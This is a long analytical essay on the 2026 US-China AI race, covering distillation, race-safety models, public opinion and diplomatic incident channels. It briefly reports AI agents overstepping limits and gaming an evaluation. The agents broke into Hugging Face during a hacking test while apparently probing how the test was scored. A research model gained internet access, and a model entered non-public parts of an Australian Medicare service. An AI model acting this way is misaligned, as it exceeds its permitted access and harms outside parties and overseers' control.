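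This race also crosses borders. Moonshot, a Beijing company, sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro model at the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers have also built products on Chinese open-weight models. The nuclear race had no equivalent, since Soviet weapons designers did not compete for American customers.

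A company can also do well in second or third place. It may still rush, because investors have paid for growth and customers can switch suppliers easily, but it does not need to fear for its country's survival, as states racing each other do.

### How "falling behind" became policy

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the Chinese player Ke Jie, then the world's best at the board game Go. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor in Beijing, later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". That July the Chinese government published a plan to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

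American officials soon used similar language. In 2018 Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official, said there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was not yet in it. Two years later Will Roper, an Air Force procurement official, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Both remarks appear in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), an article from CNAS, a Washington research group.

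For years, American officials had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals in important technologies. In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said this was no longer enough and that the country needed as large a lead as possible. In January 2025 President Trump made "global AI dominance" official policy. The same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that conflicted with the national strategy of dominance.

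A government that aims to be two generations ahead can tell when it has succeeded and ease off. Aiming for the largest possible lead or for secure dominance gives officials no reason to stop, because nobody can say when either has been achieved.

Fear of China has also become an argument against regulation. Leading the Future, a political campaign fund backed by an OpenAI co-founder and Andreessen's firm, says AI rules would help China gain superiority. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the underlying assumption that a country becomes safer by racing ahead without safety measures. A better weapon may deter an enemy, but it does not protect its owner from accidents with it.

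During the missile gap of the late 1950s, many American leaders thought they were behind the Soviet Union when they were far ahead. In 2026, American leaders correctly say they are ahead, but they fear losing the lead. Outsiders can also check more of the evidence now, since anyone with enough chips can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it, whereas no American could inspect a Soviet missile in 1959.

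But people who benefit from the fear still help to spread it, as the Air Force did in the 1950s. In May 2026 Anthropic called for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, secured through tighter chip controls and action against Chinese companies that copy American models. These measures would also hurt Anthropic's competitors. Its warning may still be right, but its commercial interest is a good reason to prefer measurements from people with less at stake.

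### Three months behind, or seven

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so most estimates of China's position compare them with closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a common scale and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Epoch AI does much the same with its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only tests of hacking and computer security. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 sets of test questions and separates the public sets from those the testers keep private.

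| Source | What it compares | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Best open-weight models, public questions | 4 to 6 months |
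| *How far behind are open models?* | Best open-weight models, private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 only because no better open-weight model appeared. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, when the gap was 52 days. That date is fairer for comparing China with the United States, though not for comparing open-weight models with closed ones. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the Chinese lead among open models was about as long as the American lead overall.

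Tests with private questions probably show a larger gap because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. The true gap in everyday work may therefore be longer than three months. None of these measures covers unreleased models, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes a related danger, that an adversary can fake an AI advance fairly easily and rivals may then spend heavily trying to match something that does not exist. Public testing has reduced this danger for models on sale, but not for secret military systems.

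A model can also be months behind and still be dangerous. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used published fixes to work out how to attack six versions of Firefox whose users had not yet received those fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

China is much further behind in compute than in models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. The American share is about seven times as large, a gap of nearly three doublings. The capacity added worldwide doubles about every nine months. If American capacity has grown at that rate, China now has roughly what the United States had two years ago. Its models are only months behind, so its companies must be using their chips more efficiently, borrowing from American models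 or both.

### The dispute over distillation

American officials put much of the emphasis on Chinese companies' borrowing from American models. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

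According to the agencies, the Chinese companies wanted answers to train their own models on, and collected them by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers and sending questions through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the questions came from. If an American company blocked one route, the software switched to another. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to companies breaking the suppliers' terms of use and copying abilities that the suppliers had restricted.

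The main disagreement is about how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. The agencies call it the core of the six companies' development strategy. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output, partly to make up for limits on chips. Moonshot attributes the improvement in Kimi K3, released in July, to its own changes in the network's design and training procedure. 佘 adds that Moonshot improved on K3 in October, after American companies had strengthened their defences against copying.

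Both sides could be partly right. A company can design a better network and still train it on a rival's answers, and Moonshot might have collected useful answers before the defences improved. Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions that developers use in the first stage of training, but they are plenty for post-training. The agencies' figures show that copying was extensive, but they don't measure how much it improved the Chinese models.

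Soviet spies also copied American work, but the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium before it had a bomb. With distillation, a rival can copy part of a finished model's ability from a product on sale. This makes it hard for American companies to widen their lead, because rivals can use each better model they sell to train their own. Anthropic avoided this by withholding Mythos Preview from the public, but a company that withheld all its best models would lose the sales that pay for the next ones. Competition between companies therefore helps China keep up.

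### Whether China has the same goal

China's published plans do not include a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, though some American politicians and executives assume that China is in one. The goal of the 2017 plan was leadership in AI generally, and the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents across the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a book chapter that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites.

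Chinese companies have been more open about aiming to match or surpass human intelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as a goal in September 2025, and DeepSeek's founder has long spoken of matching human intelligence. The government may also be changing its view. In 2026 the head of state security, Chen Yixin, used the Communist Party's main journal to call for special protection of "national strategic assets", and in October Beijing proposed export controls on some AI technology.

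American scientists have raced against an imagined rival before, when many joined the atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The *Bulletin* article explains that German leaders had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, because a bomb would come too late to affect the war. It argues that the scientists were right to start, given how little they knew, but that better intelligence could have reduced the need for the project.

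China's case is less clear than Germany's, because its companies are building advanced models. The evidence supports the claim that China is racing to build capable AI, but not that Beijing has made superintelligence its goal. American talk of dominance could lead Chinese leaders to adopt that goal, much as the American missile programme encouraged the Soviet build-up of the 1960s.

### Ferguson's case for détente

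The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) takes the nuclear comparison further than most. In a paper dated 2 June 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*), he describes two races without effective restraint, one between about five American companies, which he compares to the Mafia families in *The Godfather*, and one between the United States and China. He argues that calming the race between the two countries would also reduce the pressure on the companies to behave ruthlessly.

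Ferguson begins his account of the race between states with Mythos Preview. He writes that for at least six months the United States would have a model able to break into most computer systems and China would not. He compares this to the period from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Chinese leaders might fear an American cyberattack and decide to act first. Their most obvious move would be to take control of the waters around Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. They might not need to invade, because they could begin by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports.

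He therefore recommends détente, an easing of tension like that of the 1970s, based on AI arms control. The two governments would agree to prevent the spread of models as powerful as Mythos, and the companies would stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

The comparison with 1945 to 1949 is weak. The Soviet Union had no bombs in those years, whereas China has models that rank a few months behind the best. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. The United States does not have the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

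The American nuclear monopoly also offers only weak support for Ferguson's prediction of a pre-emptive move. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, but it built its own bomb rather than attack American forces to prevent them from using theirs. Ferguson partly credits President Truman's restraint and sees less restraint in Washington now. However, China already has nuclear weapons, so an American government planning a crippling cyberattack would have to consider nuclear retaliation. A Chinese move against Taiwan could start the war that Chinese leaders were trying to avoid.

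Ferguson acknowledges that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, which is a problem for his remedy. He replies that China should want to negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, when it refused the Baruch Plan. Beijing would see an agreement that froze the American lead much as Stalin saw that plan.

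A narrower agreement has better prospects. Both governments have reason to keep the most dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, just as both superpowers wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. The leader could also offer the country behind it something in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a bargain in which the country behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of being first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

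Détente would probably change less for the companies than Ferguson hopes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still compete for the same customers even if relations with China were excellent.

### An arms race or a technology race

Paul Scharre, who wrote the CNAS article, objects to calling this an arms race. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, not a weapon like a missile. Countries may be racing to adopt it across their economies, which can matter more than any one weapon. In 1790 China produced about a third of the world's manufactured goods and Europe about a quarter. By 1900, after Europe had industrialised, Europe produced 62 percent and China 6 percent, and Europe's military power had grown along with its industry.

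Most spending on AI, unlike spending in an arms race, is not a reaction to a rival country. If China gave up AI tomorrow, OpenAI would still build data centres to compete with Google. The American missile programme of 1960, by contrast, would have lost most of its purpose without the Soviet Union.

The line between a general-purpose technology and a weapon has become less clear since Scharre wrote in 2021. A model that repairs software can also find ways to attack it. The American military used Claude with a targeting system called Maven in the 2026 war with Iran, though Ferguson thinks press reports exaggerated AI's role. In January the Pentagon announced a strategy to put AI first throughout the armed forces.

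"Technology race" is a more accurate name for the overall competition, of which an arms race is one part. Hatz finds that researchers often use this broader term, and that some prefer to compare AI with the Space Race, in which prestige was a major motive. Scharre warns that, whatever the competition is called, governments that believe they are in a race may skip tests and deploy unsafe systems.

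### How a shrinking lead reduces caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of precaution, *s*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

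A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that everyone knows the leader's capability is greater than the second team's by *d*. If the leader takes precautions *s*, the second team can overtake it only by reducing its own to just below *s* − *d*, and its gamble is then worth *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will hold back as long as

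*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which means *s* ≤ *d* ÷ *e*

The leader can take precautions only up to a level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. Beyond that level, the second team has a reason to cut corners and overtake.

If a team could save six months by dropping every precaution, a six-month lead would equal a *d* of 1. The six-month saving is an invented figure.

| Leader's lead | Precautions if *e* = 1 | Precautions if *e* = 0.5 |
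|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 50% | 100% |
| 2 months | 33% | 67% |
| 1 month | 17% | 33% |

The model sets the chance of disaster at 100 percent minus a team's level of precaution, so it assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Between bitter rivals, the chance rises from 50 to 83 percent as the lead shrinks from three months to one. These figures are not forecasts, because they depend on that assumption. The important result is that the risk rises as the lead shrinks.

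The table also shows the best argument for keeping a lead over China, which is that a lead gives the leader time to be cautious. This holds only if the leader uses the time that way. Reducing enmity works just as well in the model, because halving *e* allows as many extra precautions as doubling the lead.

Adding competitors usually makes disaster more likely. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and capabilities range from 0 to 1, two bitter rivals each take half of full precautions, while five each take only a fifth. Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the risk. With two such teams, the average chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither knows the capabilities and 67 percent if both do, because the leader then takes only the precautions its lead allows, and that lead is often small.

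A false belief about the size of a lead can be worse than the truth, however. If a leader three months ahead thinks its lead is only one month, it unnecessarily cuts its precautions from 50 to 17 percent. *Information Hazards in AI Races* makes the same point about overestimating a rival, as happened with the missile gap. Such an error leads to more weapons in Richardson's equations, but here it reduces safety. Good measurements of the gap between competitors are therefore most useful when a lead is larger than people fear.

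The model has one prize and one winner, whereas several AI companies can make money at once, and customers may leave a company whose product is unsafe. The model also leaves out government. If a law made every team take full precautions, all of them would slow down by the same amount and the most capable would still win. American companies could therefore accept strict common rules without changing their ranking, but they could still fall behind a foreign rival that the law does not cover.

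### When the country behind takes the risk

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race is most dangerous when it is close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, reaches a different conclusion using a model in which two states can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. Waiting makes the technology safer to use, but a rival may win in the meantime.

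An example with invented odds shows why being behind can make a state reckless. Suppose a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and a rival's victory as a loss of *e*. If a state rushes out an untested system, it has a 20 percent chance of disaster, a 40 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of losing to the rival, for an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.4*e*. If it is well behind and waits, it has a 90 percent chance of losing to the rival, for an expected loss of 0.9*e*. Rushing therefore has the lower expected loss whenever *e* is greater than 0.4.

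If enmity (*e*) is 0.8, the state that is behind rushes, because its expected loss is 0.72 if it waits and 0.52 if it rushes. If it catches up and has an even chance of winning by waiting, its expected loss from waiting falls to 0.40, so it waits. If *e* is 0.3, it waits even when behind, because its expected loss is 0.27 if it waits and 0.32 if it rushes. A state so far behind that its rushed system would win only 5 percent of the time also does better to wait, even when *e* is 0.8.

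The most dangerous rival is therefore one that is hostile and behind but still has a chance of winning. China in 2026 is behind but certainly has a chance, so much of the danger depends on how bad each government thinks the other's victory would be. American efforts to hold China back could reduce the danger if they left it too far behind to compete, but could increase it if they left it desperate and still able to compete. Stafford and colleagues recommend caution about deliberately widening or narrowing the gap. In their model, reducing enmity is the only change that never raises the risk.

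They also find that safety research can increase the total danger. If engineers make a powerful system somewhat safer, a government that had considered it too risky may start using it. Further safety improvements eventually outweigh this effect. Safety work should continue, but the finding is a reason to test whether a safer system is safe enough.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the idea that falling behind encourages risk. Participants in a race game could choose safe or unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to what their opponents had just done. Their general willingness to take risks did not fully explain these choices. Players have much less to lose than a government or a company, and no advisers or voters to answer to, but the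 result makes it harder to blame unsafe development only on reckless individuals.

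## Public alarm and the first limits on AI, 2023 to December 2026

People who build AI were among the first to warn the public about it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory paused.

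On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The reference to nuclear war was meant to convey how serious the danger was, and the statement did not propose a treaty. It was short enough for people who disagreed on many other issues to sign, but it did not commit them to any action, and all three companies kept building larger models.

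In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission played down the danger of its own bomb tests, whereas the AI executives warned about their own products. This made the danger more believable, but it was also harder to judge why the executives were giving the warnings.

### Marches and data centres

Street protests against AI were still small in early 2026. PauseAI, a group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international halt to training the most powerful models. In September 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. A march through London's King's Cross on 28 February 2026, which *MIT Technology Review* described as one of the biggest of its kind, drew a couple of hundred people, compared with about a million at the nuclear freeze rally in New York in 1982.

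Opposition to data centres has been broader and more effective. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed by March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Most of the $64 billion was for projects that were delayed rather than cancelled. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres.

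Local opponents of data centres talk mainly about electricity bills, water and noise, and many have no view on whether AI could cause human extinction. A developer usually needs local permission to build a data centre, so residents can object at a council meeting before construction starts, but there is no such meeting before a company releases a model.

### What people told pollsters

These American polls asked about quite different things:

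| Poll | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 adults | The possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46 percent very or somewhat concerned |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80 percent in favour |
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 adults | How the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel | 50 percent more concerned than excited, 10 percent more excited |
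| NBC News, February–March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 57 percent thought the risks were greater |
| Gallup, March 2026 | About 1,000 adults | Building an AI data centre in their area | 71 percent opposed |

The survey questions in the table are worded differently, so they cannot show whether alarm grew between 2023 and 2026. But Pew has asked its question repeatedly, and the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025. That is unusually high, since the median across 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025 was 34 percent. In the 2026 Gallup survey, 53 percent of Americans opposed a nuclear power station in their area, fewer than opposed an AI data centre.

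People fear AI for different reasons. Pew asked those who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words, and the most common answer, from 27 percent, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. In an Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults for Reuters in August 2025, 77 percent worried that people would use AI to cause political chaos, and 71 percent worried that it would put too many people out of work permanently. Many people worry about extinction when a pollster brings it up, but it doesn't seem to be the first thing most of them think of.

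### How the alarm differs from the campaign against fallout

The campaigners of the 1950s could point to strontium-90 in children's teeth, which volunteers could collect without anyone's permission. There is no comparable measurement of the danger from AI. Capability tests measure what a model can do, not what harm it is causing. Incident reports come closer, and OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to *Fortune*. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and an increase in cases could mean worse behaviour or just better reporting. Outsiders also cannot test a model that a company has not released.

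Opponents of fallout disagreed about disarmament, but nearly all of them wanted governments to stop testing. Critics of AI share no such demand. The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Others want to protect jobs, children or artists, or to keep data centres out of their area. A government could meet several of these demands without slowing development of the most powerful models.

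A pause in training would also be much harder to check than a halt to atmospheric nuclear tests, whose debris drifted across borders. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are calculating. A company that stopped training could use the same chips to answer customers' questions, and the building would look just as busy from outside.

Finally, an American family could support a ban on nuclear testing without giving up anything in daily life, whereas many ChatGPT users would lose something if it disappeared. They are therefore more likely to ask for a safer product than for none, even though, judging by Gallup's 80 percent, they are not content with how companies develop AI.

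Data-centre opponents have three advantages that other critics of AI lack. They can measure a building's demand for electricity, their request is simple, and anyone can see whether the company has built the data centre. These advantages probably help explain their success. But a company refused by one county may build in the next, so unless refusals become widespread, they will limit local nuisance more than they limit AI.

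### July to September 2026: a break-in, a letter and two pauses

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 also affected outsiders, but it had victims whom newspapers could name and photograph, whereas the break-in injured nobody.

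On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the American government. It asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning work in which AI helps to build its successors. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The 2023 letter had been easy to ignore because a company that stopped alone had no way to know whether its rivals had stopped too, and the new letter addressed that weakness.

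OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

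Under the 1958 test moratorium, three rival governments all stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years. OpenAI's pause was more like shutting down a reactor for repairs, since it alone stopped its largest training runs, for less than two weeks, to fix a fault. The pause still had some value because it showed that the company could stop those runs. But it gave no other company a reason to stop and set no limit on what OpenAI would train next.

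### The White House Accord and the charge of regulatory capture

On 29 September companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. His administration calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, not only systems that surpass people. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who would presumably check them.

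The Accord is not legally binding. A company that publicly broke a promise might face a claim that it had deceived customers, but it would not lose a licence, because it does not need one. The Accord also does not cover Chinese developers. The auditors may be its most useful part, if they can inspect the companies and publish what they find.

Amodei wanted Congress to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

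David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", which means rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The charge is reasonable for assessments and outside tests, which cost about the same for a small laboratory as for a large one and so favour companies that are already rich. A $10 million bill would matter little to Anthropic but could put a young competitor out of business. The charge is weak for a waiting period, which restricts whoever has the strongest model, and in late 2026 that was often Anthropic. Rules written with an incumbent's help can still be good, as long as someone else decides what counts as passing.

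A more serious problem with the waiting period is that 90 days would be almost as long as the American lead over the best Chinese open-weight model, which Raschka put at 93 days in December. The company would lose less than that suggests, since it could continue other work and keep selling the model, but American laboratories would accept the wait more easily if Chinese ones had to wait too.

### The incident channel agreed in September

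American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI then lapsed. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) says the two governments did not agree to start a new dialogue until Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

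In September, a group of American and Chinese security experts described a crisis that such a dialogue might prevent. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The experts proposed keeping AI away from nuclear systems, requiring human control over serious cyberattacks and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

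The two governments took up only the last of these that month. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where American officials proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Trump and Xi agreed to it at the White House a few days later.

The two governments published separate summaries that match closely, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place by November, and the Chinese government wrote that it would be in November. The White House also reported that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese summary uses "AI"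 throughout. China's foreign ministry separately announced a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi had both rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow down. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

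The public summaries also left out nearly everything officials would need to use the channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. Two months later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

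The United States and China may find it difficult to agree on what counts as an incident. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's security as well as to international security. Chinese officials might therefore want to be warned about a model that spreads political material that China forbids but American officials would regard as free speech.

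The US government also cannot quickly tell China about an AI incident unless American companies are required to report incidents to it promptly. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government did not hear about the incident until September, according to *Information Age*.

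### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue had not listed those subjects.

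Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The same day, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Reuters reported that he also said he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were good. Trump did not say what the guardrails were. The two positions are compatible, since a president can reject global rules and still want an understanding with one rival.

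The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as first applying the agreement to "any military decisions", then only to "major" military actions and operations. The first version would cover a drone choosing its own target in a skirmish, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign.

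The Chinese government's published account does not confirm either version. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the official summary posted by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, reports that Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence. It does not mention military decisions or the incident channel. Chinese summaries often leave out details, so the omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong, but the public evidence for an agreement on military decisions comes from only one side.

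| Step | American account | Chinese account | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Which incidents count, who answers, what follows an alert |
| AI dialogue | Risks and benefits, testing before release, human control | Risks and benefits | Participants and detailed agenda |
| Guardrails | Trump: both leaders think them good | Xi: prevent security risks and keep AI under human control | What the guardrails are |
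| Humans in military decisions | Bessent: agreed by both leaders | Absent from the published summary | Which decisions, and how much involvement is enough |

None of these steps is legally binding. The firmest AI limit between the two countries is Washington's restriction on China's access to advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department tightened it on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including for chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. Bessent saw no conflict, because in his view keeping humans in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". But Chinese officials have to decide whether to share details of a failed AI system with a government that is trying to hold their industry back.

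### The AI channel and the 1963 hotline

Officials and reporters often liken the new channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Both are meant to stop a rival from misreading an accident, and neither limits what either country can build. The hotline agreement was a signed document that specified the machines, the cable route and the languages, while the AI channel so far consists of a sentence in each government's summary. But the AI channel was less than three months old by December 2026, and the United States and the Soviet Union took six months to get from a separate American proposal to a signed agreement.

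The hotline also had a simpler purpose, which was to carry messages between leaders. They could write about whatever they chose, so nobody had to define an incident. The leaders also controlled the weapons, at least in principle. An AI incident may begin inside a private company, and the first person to notice it may be an engineer who has never spoken to a diplomat.

A closer precedent is the American-Soviet agreement of September 1971 on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, which required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices for exchanging such notices. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, suggests them as a model, provided that the new channel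 avoids their limitations. The nuclear offices had regular work because later treaties required notices of missile tests and movements. Staff who exchange routine messages every week know whom to call and can tell when something is unusual. An AI office used only for emergencies might go untested until the first emergency.

Whether a warning is believed may depend on when it arrives. Suppose a government finds an intruder in a military network and thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Its rival then sends a message blaming a runaway model. If the rival always sends such a message after an accident, and half the time after an attack as a cover story, the chance that it was an accident rises only to

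0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 67 percent

Now suppose the message arrives before the victim has noticed anything. An attacker would hardly ever send it then, because it would give the attack away. If the rival manages to warn this early after half of all accidents but only 5 percent of attacks, the chance of an accident is

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 91 percent

These odds are invented, but they show why speed matters so much. Sending a prompt warning has some downside for an attacker and little for an honest government, whereas a late warning is easy to fake. With a delay like the one in the Australian case, the channel would lose most of its value.

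### Early arms control or only its language

Lonergan classes the American-Chinese steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental war. The steps do not qualify as arms control by the usual definition because, as she notes, they come without enforcement or verification and would not change the balance of AI power.

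This is less dismissive than it sounds, because the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow was a measure of that kind. But the partial test ban followed the hotline agreement within two months, after five years of talks about which tests each side could detect. American and Chinese officials have not yet done the equivalent for AI.

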